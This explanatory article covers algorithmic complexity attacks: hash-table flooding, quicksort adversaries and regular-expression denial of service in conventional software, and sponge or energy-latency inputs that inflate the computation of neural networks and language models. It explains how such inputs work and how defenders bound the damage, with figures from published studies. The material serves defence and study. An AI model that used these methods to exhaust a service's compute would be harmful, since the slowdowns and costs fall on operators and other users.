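# Algorithmic complexity attacks and sponge examples: inputs that make software and neural networks do too much work

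## What makes one small input expensive to process

An algorithmic complexity attack is a denial-of-service attack that uses inputs chosen to trigger a program's slow worst case. The attacker sends little traffic, and each input is small and valid, so the damage comes from the work the program does to process it. The equivalent for neural networks is a sponge example, an input designed to make a network use more energy or time than it would on ordinary inputs of the same size. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies these "energy-latency attacks" as attacks on availability, which disrupt other users' timely and reliable access to a service. It distinguishes them from attacks on integrity, which aim to produce a wrong answer, and attacks on privacy, which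 aim to obtain secret data.

### How work grows with the input

Programmers describe the work a procedure does by how its number of steps grows with the size of the input. Reading through a list of names once is linear work, because doubling the list doubles the steps. Comparing every name with every other name, for example to find duplicates, is quadratic work, because the steps grow with the square of the list's length. Making the input ten times larger multiplies linear work by 10 and quadratic work by 100. The pairwise comparison takes about 5,000 steps for 100 names, too few for anyone to notice, but about 5 billion for 100,000 names.

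The work an algorithm does depends only partly on the size of its input, since two inputs of the same size can require very different amounts. The worst case is the most work an algorithm can need on an input of a given size, and the average case is the work it needs on typical inputs of that size. The gap between them is small for some algorithms and large for others. Quicksort, a widely used sorting algorithm, typically needs about 20 million steps to sort a million items, but certain orderings push its simplest version towards a trillion.

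Engineers know about worst cases but usually design for the average, with decent reasons. A worst-case estimate is safe but can be very pessimistic, because the input that triggers the worst case may never turn up in years of normal use. The method with the bad worst case is often simpler, or faster on everyday data. Capacity planning and prices also follow typical traffic. All of this assumes that inputs arrive more or less by chance. Crosby and Wallach showed in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (2003) that this assumption fails when someone picks the inputs on purpose.

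*SlowFuzz* (Petsios, 2017), a paper on a tool that automatically searches for slow inputs, defines a program as having an algorithmic complexity vulnerability when its worst case is significantly slower than its average case for inputs that a user controls. By this definition, a routine with a very slow worst case is not vulnerable if only the operator's own data reach it, and neither is a public-facing routine whose worst case takes about as much work as its average case.

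### Denial of service by volume and by work

The familiar kind of denial-of-service attack floods a server with more requests or data than its network connection or connection tables can hold. Defenders respond by limiting request rates, filtering traffic and keeping spare capacity. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering systems from driving to language models, contrasts this with attacks that increase the work per request. In these attacks, a single well-formed input of ordinary size causes disproportionate computation inside the program, so it often passes the request-rate and message-size filters that stop a flood.

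A limit on request counts misses these attacks because it ignores how much work each request takes. Suppose, with invented but realistic numbers, that a service allows each customer ten requests per second and an ordinary request takes 10 milliseconds of processor time. A customer at the limit then uses a tenth of one processor. If each request is hostile and takes two seconds, the customer is still within the limit but demands 20 seconds of processor time every second, enough to fully occupy twenty processors.

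Request counts can misrepresent load even without an attacker. *Handling Overload*, a chapter in Google's handbook on running large services, reports that modelling capacity as queries per second "often makes for a poor metric", because requests differ vastly in the resources they use and the ratios shift, sometimes drastically, when someone releases new software. Google's engineers also found that visible features of a request, such as how many records it reads, were unreliable measures. They instead measured capacity in resources and set each customer's limit in the same unit. In their example, a service with 10,000 processors allows its largest customers 4,000 seconds of processor time per second, and any customer not listed individually 500. Such a limit accounts for a request that uses a lot of processor time, but only if the operator can tell how much each request used, which Google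 describes as tricky on servers where several requests share the same threads.

### How a neural network spends its effort

A neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by weights, which are values set during training, and adds up the products. Most common networks perform the same sequence of computations with the same weights whatever the input contains. *Dynamic Neural Networks* (2021), a survey of the alternatives, calls these networks static. A static network needs the same number of multiplications for any two photographs of equal size, so an attacker can do little to increase the work by altering the pixels. Attackers exploit departures from this pattern, most of which exist to save computation on typical inputs.

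Multiplication also uses less energy than moving the weights from memory to the processor. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that fetching 64 bits from a separate memory chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while one arithmetic operation takes a few. Those figures are representative of an older generation of chips, but the ratio of roughly a thousand to one has not narrowed as processors improved. An input that causes more memory traffic can therefore raise energy use much more than a count of multiplications would suggest.

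Some specialised chips save work by skipping zeros. Many networks replace every negative value inside a layer with zero, and a product with zero adds nothing to the sum, so these chips leave out the multiplication and the memory access that goes with it. The share of internal values that are zero is called activation sparsity, and it changes from input to input. If 60% of the values are normally zero and the chip skips all of them, an input that produces no zeros needs 2.5 times the usual multiplications. This is the maximum, because no multiplications are then skipped. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, notes that attacks on sparsity rely on hardware built to exploit it, and Gu and colleagues add that ordinary graphics processors generally do not skip scattered zeros by themselves. Operators using those processors therefore have little saving to lose.

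Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes two phases. The model first processes all the prompt's tokens at the same time, which suits parallel hardware. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it, so a longer output takes longer to produce. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) explains that each of these steps is a full pass through the model, and that most of the time goes to moving bytes.

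The data moved for each new token includes the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the text. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, Patel and Singh calculate that the weights take up 16 gigabytes, while the cache for one request takes up about half a gigabyte at roughly 4,000 tokens and 17 gigabytes at roughly 128,000. A single request therefore moves about twice as many bytes per new token at the longer length as at the shorter one. A server handling many requests together can read the weights once for all of them, but it must read a separate cache for each.

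The number of steps matters more than the growth of each step. A model stops writing when it produces an end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of its output, or when it reaches a length limit set by the operator. Nobody can tell from the prompt how long the output will be. An ordinary question might produce 200 tokens of output and another question of the same length 4,000, which takes twenty times as many passes through the model. Reasoning models widen this range further because they write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer.

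Some networks adjust how much they compute while they run. In an early-exit design, the network checks its provisional answer at several points and stops once its confidence passes a threshold, so only hard inputs go through every layer. If a twelve-layer network normally stops after four layers, an input that keeps its confidence low makes it run three times as many. Other designs discard unpromising parts of the input as they go, or send each token to a few specialised sub-networks out of many. Rathnasuriya, Li and colleagues (2025) review attacks on such adaptive systems in *SoK* and sort them by what varies: the computation within one pass, the number of passes, or the number of outputs that a later stage must handle.

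The amount of work an object detector does can depend on how many outputs its network produces. The detector first proposes many candidate boxes around possible objects, and a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes overlapping boxes drawn around the same object. Common versions of NMS compare boxes with one another, so in the worst case the work grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes. This is the duplicate-names problem again, except that the network itself produces the list, and the list's length can't be predicted from the size of the photograph.

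Gu and colleagues call the common mechanism intermediate-work amplification. The number of boxes, tokens or active values inside the system depends on the input, and a later step needs more computation as that number rises. The possible increase varies widely. With skipped zeros and early exits, an attacker can do little more than undo the savings in computation, although Gu and colleagues note that the total sometimes exceeds that of an equivalent static network. Text generation has no such ceiling below its length limit, which operators often set high to allow long legitimate answers.

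### Expressing the damage, and what the attacker can see

The usual measure of an attack is the amplification factor, the cost of a hostile input divided by the cost of a comparable ordinary input. Gu and colleagues take the median over a set of ordinary inputs as the denominator, because a single reference input can make the ratio look like almost anything:

amplification factor = cost of the hostile input ÷ median cost of comparable ordinary inputs

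Two inputs are comparable if they are similar in size, are for similar tasks, and run on the same model with the same settings, hardware and load. A factor may be very large because its denominator is tiny, so the absolute amount of work should appear next to it.

The amplification factor can't be interpreted without knowing whether it measures operations, tokens, energy or time. Suppose a request normally takes 40 milliseconds, 2 of them in one vulnerable step. An attack that makes that step take 20 times as long adds 38 milliseconds, so the whole request takes 78. The amplification factor is 20 for the step's time and just under 2 for the request's. Both figures are correct, but a paper that reports only the first can badly mislead readers about the second.

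Results also depend on the attacker's access. A white-box attacker can see the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the responses. NIST treats white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the strongest adversary, and black-box attacks as more practical because they use only the interface open to every customer. If a company keeps a model on its own servers, a white-box result is therefore closer to an upper estimate than to a forecast. Attackers do have white-box access to any model whose weights anyone can download. Secrecy gives limited protection in any case, because attackers can still measure response time, and Gu and colleagues point to black-box attacks that work from timing alone.

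### Three harms

The first harm is slower service. A request that takes a lot of computation occupies a processor while other people's requests wait, so latency, the time from receiving an input to delivering the result, rises even for users who sent ordinary requests. Operators often watch p99 latency, the response time that 99% of requests stay within, because the average can look acceptable while one user in fifty waits half a minute.

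The second effect is a drained battery or a larger bill. A battery-powered sensor that draws ten times its planned energy will run flat before its task is over. In a data centre, an operator who automatically adds servers when responses slow down may keep the service fast and learn of the attack only when the bill arrives.

The third harm is a missed deadline, which can be dangerous even when the answer is right. A car that detects a pedestrian one second late may have no time left to brake. Whether a slowdown causes this harm depends on the slack, the time between finishing and the deadline. If a camera system normally takes 15 milliseconds, a threefold slowdown brings it to 45, which meets a deadline of 100 milliseconds but misses one of 30. Monitoring accuracy alone may not reveal the slowdown, because some of these attacks leave the prediction unchanged.

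### The order of the defender's work

The defender first finds where the amount of work depends on what an input contains. In conventional software, these places are the routines that sort, search, match or unpack data from outsiders. In a machine-learning system, they are the internal counts described above and any later stage that processes the model's output.

*HotFuzz* (2020), a paper on automated testing for algorithmic complexity vulnerabilities, observes that every definition of such a vulnerability contains a threshold of acceptable resource use, explicit or implicit. It also warns against looking only at growth rates, because constant factors matter in practice and a linear routine can still be far too slow. A team that has never written down how many milliseconds or tokens one request may use cannot tell whether a given input is an attack, a bug or just a hard question.

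A defender who has a threshold can enforce it as a compute budget, a limit on the work that one request, user or stage may use. Whether the budget helps depends on where it is applied. An admission cap limits what enters an expensive stage, and an emission cap limits what leaves it. A detector that reports at most 100 objects may still compare 20,000 candidate boxes to choose them, in which case the emission cap shortens the list of results without reducing the work.

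The last step is to test the limit. The defender can use ordinary traffic to check whether it obstructs legitimate users, but needs an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, to check whether it stops attackers.

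## Protecting hash tables and sorting routines

A hash table lets a program find an item by its key, such as the name of a field in a web form, without searching everything it has stored. The table is an array of numbered slots. To store an item, the program uses a hash function to turn the key into an arbitrary-looking number, then reduces that number to a slot number. To find the item, it repeats the calculation and goes straight to that slot. When there are about as many slots as keys, most slots hold no more than one or two keys, and a lookup takes about one step however large the table grows.

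Two keys collide when they land in the same slot. In a common design, each slot holds a list, and the program compares a new key with every key already on that list to see whether it is a duplicate. Ordinary keys spread out, so the lists stay short. If all the keys land in one slot, the table becomes a single long list, and every insertion is a walk along it. The first key needs no comparisons, the second needs one, and the ten-thousandth needs 9,999:

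0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9,999 = (10,000 × 9,999) ÷ 2 ≈ 50 million comparisons

Ten thousand well-spread keys take roughly 10,000 steps, so the amplification factor in operations is about 5,000. Doubling the number of keys doubles the factor.

According to Crosby and Wallach, the attacker must know the hash function, be able to choose or predict the keys, and get enough of them into the table. A defender can mix a secret random number into the hash function so that the attacker no longer knows the function, or limit how many keys enter the table. The defender can also accept the collisions and store the keys from each crowded slot in a structure that stays fast.

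### The measurements of 2003

The idea is older than Crosby and Wallach's paper. *Hash-flooding DoS reloaded*, by Aumasson, Bernstein and Boßlet, traces it to a July 1998 article on port-scan detectors by the programmer Solar Designer. Crosby and Wallach contributed measurements of the attack on widely used software.

Crosby and Wallach got their clearest result from two versions of the Perl programming language with different hash functions. They computed a set of short colliding strings for each version in about an hour. Inserting about 90,000 strings from the matching set took 6,506 seconds in one version and 6,838 in the other, nearly two hours each. Each set took less than two seconds in the other version, so the collisions caused the slowdown, not the strings themselves. The attack increased processor time by a factor of more than 3,000.

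The Squid web proxy, which keeps copies of web pages for faster access, slowed down much less. Loading about 143,000 colliding addresses took 14.57 minutes, compared with 10.55 minutes for random ones. The collisions added 1.7 milliseconds to a request that otherwise took about 4.4, an amplification factor of 1.4 in time. Crosby and Wallach ran Squid in an artificial set-up that stressed one hash table, and they did not consider the result conclusive evidence of a serious attack.

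Their most detailed test was on Bro, a program that watches a network for signs of intrusion. Bro's port-scan detector stored source addresses and port numbers in a hash table with a very simple hash function. Bro used 0.86 minutes of processor time on about 64,000 random packets and 44.5 minutes on the same number of packets chosen to collide in the table. This was about 52 times as much for the whole program and over 2,000 times as much for the hash-table code alone. Bro's capacity fell from 1,200 packets per second to 24.

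On live traffic, the attack needed only 16 kilobits per second, a fraction of a dial-up modem's capacity. Bro fell behind, its queue filled, and the operating system discarded packets before Bro saw them. In the abstract, Crosby and Wallach report that Bro was dropping up to 71% of its traffic after six minutes. In the results section, 71% is the average over a run of a little under an hour, with the packets ordered to make each walk along the list longer. With a simpler order at the same rate, Bro lost 31%, and ten times the bandwidth raised the loss only to 78%. Losing packets is a security failure for an intrusion detector because it can miss a second attack.

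The test machine had a 450-megahertz processor, and an ordinary flood of 400 kilobits per second would have overwhelmed it, so collisions cut the bandwidth an attacker needed by a factor of about 25. Crosby and Wallach switched off Bro's other detectors and shortened one of its timeouts to save testing time. They expected a production system to use more memory and processor time than they measured.

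As a fix, they recommended universal hashing, which computer scientists had known since 1979. When the program starts, it uses a secret key to pick a hash function at random from a family. For any two different inputs, the chance that the chosen function makes them collide is below a small fixed bound. If that bound is about one divided by the number of slots, then in a table with as many slots as inputs, each input collides with about one other on average, even if an attacker chose all the inputs beforehand.

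Programmers had avoided universal hashing because they expected it to be slow. On 12-byte inputs fetched from main memory, Crosby and Wallach's version processed 33 megabytes per second, compared with 50 for the crudest function in use. The gap was much wider for data already in the processor's fast cache, a case they thought unlikely in practice. Two Perl scripts that did little except use hash tables ran at most 10% faster or slower with universal hashing.

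### The 2011 disclosure and limits on form fields

Perl and one version of Ruby adopted randomised hashing after the 2003 paper, but most other web languages did not. Alexander Klink and Julian Wälde described the consequences in *Denial of Service through hash table multi-collisions*, published by n.runs in December 2011. Web frameworks automatically load the fields of every submitted form into a hash table before the application's own code runs, so any page that accepted a form was exposed.

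The attacks used far more processor time than in 2003 because forms could be so big. A 2-megabyte form kept Tomcat, a Java web server, busy for about 44 minutes on one processor core, so someone sending 6 kilobits per second could keep that core busy permanently. A form of the same size took about six hours in typical Ruby frameworks, and a 1-megabyte form took seven minutes in Plone, a Python system. PHP would have needed four hours to process a form of the maximum size it accepted, 8 megabytes, but its time limits usually stopped the work after 30 or 60 seconds. A 500-kilobyte form was enough to use up the full 60 seconds.

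Replacing a language's hash function takes time, so the quickest response was to set limits. The CERT Coordination Center's *Hash table implementations vulnerable to algorithmic complexity attacks* (2011) recommended limiting processor time, form size and the number of fields per request. Tomcat's developers set a default limit of 10,000 fields, which keeps the worst case to the 50 million comparisons worked out above. If each comparison takes ten nanoseconds, such a request takes half a second instead of 44 minutes, though two per second would still occupy one core.

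The limit applied only to form fields, however. Ronacher (2011) pointed out in *Hash collision security issue (now public)* that Python web applications also put cookies, request headers and JSON (a text format for exchanging data between programs) into hash tables, often in code that no framework controls. Four years later the PHP developer Nikita Popov found the same gap in PHP, where the limit didn't cover JSON. A 700-kilobyte JSON input could take five seconds of processor time, and one twice as large took 20 seconds.

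Limits also interfere with legitimate applications. In the discussion after Popov's message, another PHP user reported hitting the default limit of 1,000 fields many times and having to raise it to between 3,000 and 10,000 to keep applications working. Because the worst-case work grows with the square of the number of fields, a tenfold increase in the limit allows a hundred times as much work.

### Secret keys and what attackers can still observe

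The guarantee of universal hashing holds when an attacker picks keys without learning anything about the chosen function. Aumasson and Bernstein (2012), in *SipHash*, argued that attackers often do learn something. A lookup takes slightly longer when it runs into a collision, and some applications reveal the order in which a table stores its entries. In the construction that Crosby and Wallach recommended, the hash is a weighted sum, so each collision an attacker detects gives an equation about the secret weights. With enough equations, the attacker can solve for the weights.

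It is less clear how easily an attacker can use such timing over a network. Indutny's *HashWick V8 Vulnerability* describes measuring response times to guess the secret seed of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers. The original attack ran on the same machine as the server, and Indutny called the results of a later, more ambitious attempt "murky".

Aumasson and Bernstein designed SipHash to withstand even an attacker who can see the slot of every key submitted. SipHash is a pseudorandom function, so without the secret key, nobody should be able to tell its outputs from random numbers or predict the next one, however many they have already seen. This is a much stronger property than the one universal hashing provides, which is a low chance of collision between two fixed inputs. However, the property of universal hashing has a mathematical proof, while confidence in SipHash rests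 on the failure of cryptanalysts to break it.

The only attack left against SipHash is to submit random keys and keep the ones that collide. In a table with 10,000 slots, each colliding key takes about 10,000 attempts to find, so finding 10,000 of them takes about 100 million attempts. In general, the number of colliding keys grows only with the square root of the number of keys sent, whereas with a predictable function it grows in direct proportion.

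On a 2012 desktop processor, SipHash took 141 clock cycles to hash a 16-byte key. CityHash and SpookyHash, two popular but less secure functions, took 82 and 126, and the older cryptographic function MD5 took 600. The Linux kernel's documentation (Donenfeld, *SipHash*) now recommends SipHash as a replacement for some uses of older functions.

Adding a random number to a weak function does not give the same protection. Python's developers responded to the 2011 disclosure with optional randomisation. It was off by default, according to oCERT (2011), a body that coordinated the disclosure. Aumasson and Bernstein then showed that two outputs of the new function were enough to recover its key. The 2011 disclosure had not included the randomised version of Ruby, but oCERT (2012) reported predictable collisions in it too, and Ruby's developers switched to SipHash.

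### Algorithms with a guaranteed bound

Another defense is to remove the slow case itself, and sorting is the simplest example. Quicksort picks one item, the pivot, splits the other items into those below and those above it, and then sorts each part the same way. If the pivots fall near the middle, the parts halve each time, and about 20 rounds are enough for a million items. If every pivot is nearly the smallest item left, each round removes only an item or two, and the number of rounds grows in proportion to the length of the list.

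McIlroy (1999), in *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort*, built a program that produces this outcome on purpose. It supplies the answers when quicksort compares two items, and it leaves most values undecided until it can make the current pivot come out low. The answers stay consistent with one another, so at the end they describe a real list that is slow to sort. (Tools such as SlowFuzz now search for slow inputs to programs of many other kinds.) Against the sorting routine of one Unix system, each round removed exactly two items, which gives, for an even number of items *n*:

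(*n* − 1) + (*n* − 3) + … + 1 = *n*² ÷ 4 comparisons

Under this attack, quicksort makes 250 billion comparisons to sort a million items, instead of the usual 20 million. Using the median of three sampled items as the pivot, a standard precaution, did not help. A more careful sampling method reduced the count to about 0.09 *n*², which is still quadratic.

McIlroy's method defeats even a randomly chosen pivot, but only because the adversary watches the sort and answers its comparisons as it runs. A remote attacker normally has to send the whole list in advance. A contributor to the programmers' discussion *Worst-case performance of quickSort / getPivot* explains that a slow list made for one sequence of random choices works again if the program starts from the same random seed. A fresh, unpredictable seed therefore protects against a prepared list.

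Introsort, which David Musser published in 1997, needs no secret. It runs quicksort but keeps count of how deeply the splitting has gone, and past a set depth it hands the remaining items to a method such as heapsort, whose worst case is always close to its average. The extra cost in normal use is one small check per split. Comments in OpenBSD's *antiqsort.c*, a test program built on McIlroy's method, give the number of comparisons for 4,096 items:

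| Sorting method | Comparisons under McIlroy's adversary |
|---|---|
| Quicksort with random pivot | 8,388,649 |
| Quicksort with careful sampling | 1,645,585 |
| Introsort | 151,580 |
| Heapsort | 48,233 |

A good sorting algorithm takes about 49,000 comparisons to sort 4,096 items, so the adversary makes introsort do three times as many and random-pivot quicksort about 170 times as many.

Java's developers applied the same principle to hash tables. *JEP 180* (Duigou, 2013) proposed changing a slot from a list to a balanced tree once it holds more than a certain number of keys. Each comparison in the tree rules out about half of the remaining keys. If all 10,000 keys share a slot, a well-balanced tree is about 14 levels deep, so inserting them takes on the order of 130,000 comparisons instead of 50 million. Duigou expected the overhead to be negligible.

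The tree works only if the program can tell which of two keys comes first. *Hash Collisions in Java* (Götz, 2021) describes how colliding keys brought an application to a standstill years after the repair, with every processor core at 100%. Its programmers had wrapped each text key in their own class without giving that class an ordering, so the tree didn't help. Adding an ordering fixed the application. In a test with plain text keys, the same kind of table stored 16 million colliding entries in a short time. Duigou also left two older or more specialised table types unchanged, one because existing programs depended on its order and the other because the change slowed it too much.

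### How faster code brought the problem back

Node.js runs on V8, Google's JavaScript engine. Version 24 of Node.js came with a V8 release that had switched to rapidhash, a fast hash function for text. Node.js' *Tuesday, July 15, 2025 Security Releases* (2025) warned that an attacker could produce collisions without knowing the secret seed. Cheung (2026), in *Developing a minimally HashDoS resistant, yet quickly reversible integer hash for V8*, attributes this to a configuration gap that had left rapidhash's internal constants fixed in the code. Node.js temporarily went back to the older function, and later versions generate the constants at random at startup.

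The V8 team did not class the flaw as a vulnerability, while the Node.js project rated it high. Both judgments make sense, because the flaw does more harm in a server than in a browser. In a browser, a hostile page slows down one tab, which the user can close. A Node.js server handles many users' requests on one thread, so one slow request holds up all of them.

In March 2026 Node.js fixed a second flaw in V8, in an old optimisation. For text that looks like a whole number, such as "1234", V8 stored the number itself as the hash. This let the engine convert the text back into a number without rereading it, but made collisions trivial to predict. Cheung reports that a JSON input of about 2 megabytes could occupy a powerful laptop for about half a minute. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-21717* (2026) lists four affected release lines and rates the severity as medium, at 5.9 out of 10.

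SipHash could not solve this problem, because V8 needs to recover the number from the hash. Cheung instead scrambled the number using secret random multipliers, and anyone who knows them can reverse the scrambling. With two rounds, the quality of the scrambling varied with the multipliers, so the final version uses three. Speed changed by no more than 0.2% across four standard JavaScript benchmarks. The protection is deliberately weaker than SipHash's, since it assumes that attackers cannot see hash values or measure small timing differences. Cheung describes the statistical tests of the scrambling as a basic check.

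V8 was one of several cases in 2026. vuln.today's *CWE 328*, a database listing, describes an April flaw in jq, a common tool for processing JSON. The seed was a constant in the source code, and about 100 kilobytes of JSON were enough to exploit the flaw. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-7210*, the seed in Python's XML parsers was not random enough, and a full repair requires updating both Python's code and a separate library. More than two decades after Crosby and Wallach, the defence is well known, and the failures come from mistakes in supplying the secret seed.

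### Choosing between the repairs

| Repair | Guarantee | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed algorithm | A bound on the work for every input | More complicated code, usually a small slowdown | Some keys or table types fall outside it |
| Secret randomness | Attackers cannot predict which keys collide | Slower hashing | The secret is missing, constant, guessable or leaked, or the function is weak |
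| Size limit | A bound on the work per request | Rejects some large legitimate inputs | Other entrances stay open, operators raise the limit, or many requests add up |

An algorithm with a guaranteed worst-case running time is the best choice where it is practical, because it doesn't depend on keeping a secret or finding every place where an attacker's input can enter. Programs that sort data from outsiders have little reason to use anything else. The choice is harder for hash tables. Popov rejected trees for PHP because they would have made already complex code much more complex. He also tried SipHash on both text and number keys. It slowed WordPress, a widely used publishing system, only slightly, but some operations on arrays with number keys took three times as long.

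Popov preferred to limit collisions instead of size, so that PHP would stop a script once a single slot held more than 1,000 keys. He estimated that random keys would put 20 in one slot less than once in a billion times, so honest users would hardly ever notice the limit. Another developer objected that if a server handled many connections in one process, stopping that process would cut them all off. Popov conceded that this could be worse than the original attack. A collision limit therefore needs a way to refuse the request that exceeds it without disrupting the others.

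Most operators do not choose their language's hash function, but they control software updates and request sizes. A size limit is worth keeping even on a system with a good secret key, because it still works if the key turns out to be faulty. Cheung notes that attackers could not reliably reproduce the extreme slowdown of 2026 on servers using Express, a popular Node.js framework, with its default limit of 100 kilobytes. If processing time grows with the square of the input size, cutting the input from 2 megabytes to 100 kilobytes reduces the time from half a minute to less than a tenth of a second.

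Maintainers of a hash table can also check whether the same key gets a different hash after each restart. This test detects a missing or constant seed, as in jq, but a hash function can pass it and still let attackers produce collisions without knowing the seed, as one did in 2025.

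## Protecting regular expressions, file parsers and network protocols

A weak hash table is part of a language's own code, so fixing it once protects every program written in that language. Regular expressions are harder to protect because each program has its own. A regular expression is a short pattern that describes a set of texts, such as "one or more digits" or "anything that looks like an email address". Programmers use them to check forms, read log files and filter web requests. Some patterns take an extremely long time to compare with certain texts, and an attack that sends such a text is called a regular-expression denial of service, or ReDoS.

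### Counting the attempts

Most programming languages match regular expressions by backtracking. Where the pattern allows a choice, the matcher tries one option and continues. If the rest of the text doesn't fit, it goes back and tries the next option. The matcher stops at the first success, so it usually accepts a matching text quickly, but it has to try every option before it can reject a text.

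A textbook example is `^(a+)+$`. The `^` and `$` mark the beginning and end of the text, `a+` means one or more letters "a", and the outer `+` allows one or more such groups. The pattern accepts any text made up only of the letter "a", but it doesn't specify how the letters are grouped. Three letters can be grouped as `(aaa)`, `(aa)(a)`, `(a)(aa)` or `(a)(a)(a)`. Each further letter doubles the number of groupings, because it can either join the previous group or start a new one.

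If an exclamation mark follows the letters, no grouping can succeed. A simple backtracking matcher still tries them all, including those that stop before the last letter. For *n* letters, the total is:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 attempts

With other ambiguous patterns, matching time grows more slowly. Davis, Coghlan and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS) in Practice*, describe one they found in Python's standard library and helped to repair. It accepted optional spaces, then an optional # sign, then optional spaces up to the end of the line. When the # is missing, the two runs of spaces are adjacent, so the matcher has to try every point where one could stop and the other begin. For *n* spaces followed by some other character, it takes *n* + (1 + 2 + … + *n*) steps, so the number of steps grows quadratically.

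| Characters before the mismatch | Attempts with nested groups | Steps with adjacent spaces |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 65 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 230 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 495 |
| 10,000 | a number with over 3,000 digits | 50,015,000 |

At 100 million attempts per second, the nested pattern takes about 11 seconds on 30 letters and three hours on 40. The pattern with adjacent spaces takes only half a second on 10,000 characters.

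### The Cloudflare outage of July 2019

Slow patterns also cause failures without an attacker. Cloudflare carries web traffic for its customers' sites and filters it for attacks. On 2 July 2019, one of its engineers released a filtering rule containing a slow pattern. Processors handling web traffic across its worldwide network soon reached nearly 100% use, and visitors to its customers' sites saw error pages. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, recalls hearing from a colleague that Cloudflare had lost 80% of its traffic.

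The rule contained a pattern that amounted to "any text, then any text, then an equals sign, then any text". The two adjacent "any text" parts can divide the same characters between them in many ways. In Graham-Cumming's demonstration with this simplified version, the matcher took 23 steps on a three-character text and 555 on a 22-character one. A 20-character text with no equals sign, much shorter than an ordinary web request, took 4,067 steps to reject.

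The outage lasted 27 minutes, from 13:42 to 14:09 UTC. Staff at first suspected a new kind of attack. At 14:00 they traced the problem to the filter, but they could not switch it off until 14:07, partly because their login system depended on the network that had failed.

The pattern is only one of eleven contributing causes that Graham-Cumming lists. Weeks earlier, engineers had accidentally removed a safeguard against excessive processor use while rewriting the filter to use less processor time. The tests checked whether rules caught attacks and let legitimate requests through, but not how much processor time the rules took. Cloudflare released most software in stages, starting with its own employees, but it sent filtering rules everywhere within seconds so that it could respond to new threats. The new rule was in a trial mode that blocked nothing, but the servers still ran it on real traffic.

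Cloudflare restored the safeguard and inspected all 3,868 rules by hand. It also planned to measure each rule's processor time during testing, release non-urgent rules in stages, and switch to a matcher with a guaranteed limit on running time.

### Slow patterns in published packages

Davis and colleagues looked for slow regular expressions in the public package collections for JavaScript (npm) and Python (PyPI). They downloaded the source code of 448,402 packages, more than half of the total, and extracted every pattern written out in the code. Three existing detection tools identified patterns that might be slow and proposed inputs to trigger the slowdown. The team then ran each of these patterns on inputs of increasing length and counted it as slow if any match took more than ten seconds.

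| | npm | PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| Packages examined | 375,652 | 72,750 |
| Distinct patterns | 349,852 | 63,352 |
| Slow patterns | 3,589 (1%) | 704 (1%) |
| Packages containing one | 13,018 (3%) | 705 (1%) |

Matching time grew exponentially with input length for only 7% of the slow patterns in npm and 6% in PyPI, and quadratically for about three quarters. The survey may undercount slow patterns because it missed those that programs assemble while running. It may also overstate the risk, because its longest test inputs had 100,000 to a million characters, which many systems would refuse. Davis's later thesis, *On the Impact and Defeat of Regular Expression Denial of Service* (2020), puts the share of patterns at risk at up to 10%.

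Such shares depend heavily on the definition of "slow". In *A Literature and Engineering Review of Regular Expression Denial of Service*, Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues (2025) compared 35 papers, whose thresholds ranged from one second to 100 seconds, or from 10,000 to 10 billion instructions. Only seven considered whether an outsider's text could reach the pattern in a complete application, and only one measured the slowdown for other users. Common web servers limit request headers to about 8,000 characters. At that length, a quadratic pattern needs roughly 32 million steps, or a third of a second at the speed assumed above. That is below all the time thresholds, although Bhuiyan and colleagues report that delays of under a second can harm a server.

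Researchers also disagree about whether attackers use ReDoS. Bhuiyan and colleagues knew of no public description of a real attack. *An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools* (Mahassadi, Khoury and colleagues, 2026) found that 277 of 286 ReDoS flaws published between 2019 and 2023 (97%) were on a list of vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. The list combined the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities with data from three security companies. None of the ReDoS flaws was in the government's catalogue, so all 277 came from the companies' data, which the paper does not break down. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that attackers favour ReDoS. New flaws keep appearing. Mahassadi and colleagues counted about 60 a year, and CIRCL (2026) lists one from March 2026 in the npm package picomatch.

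Detection tools are only a rough guide. Mahassadi and colleagues ran five of them on about 3,500 patterns. At least one tool flagged 1,411 patterns, but 1,051 of those were flagged by only one tool, and all five tools flagged only five. Simple rules of thumb, such as avoiding a repetition inside another repetition, are no more precise. Davis and colleagues tested three such rules, which together caught more than 80% of the slow patterns, but over 90% of the patterns they flagged were harmless. A team that scans its code therefore needs to time the flagged patterns on its own matcher and check whether text from outsiders can reach them.

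### Replacing the matcher

In 1968, Ken Thompson published a way to avoid backtracking. His matcher reads the text once and keeps a list of every position in the pattern that it could have reached. It lists each position only once, even if several routes lead there. All the groupings of 30 letters in the textbook example lead to the same few positions, so the matcher updates a short list about 30 times instead of making a billion attempts. For a given pattern, the work grows in proportion to the length of the text.

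Such a matcher cannot support some features that programmers expect, including backreferences. A backreference requires the text to repeat whatever an earlier part of the pattern matched, such as the same kind of quotation mark at both ends of a phrase. The list records positions in the pattern but not the text that led to them, so the matcher cannot check the repetition. The standard matchers in Go and Rust leave out backreferences and guarantee linear time. JavaScript's V8 engine added a linear-time matcher alongside its old one in 2020, and Microsoft's .NET did the same in 2022. According to Bhuiyan and colleagues, programmers have to switch these matchers on, in V8's case through an experimental setting in Node.js. The linear-time guarantee covers only the length of the text, so a pattern that specifies a large number of repetitions can still take a lot of time or memory to prepare.

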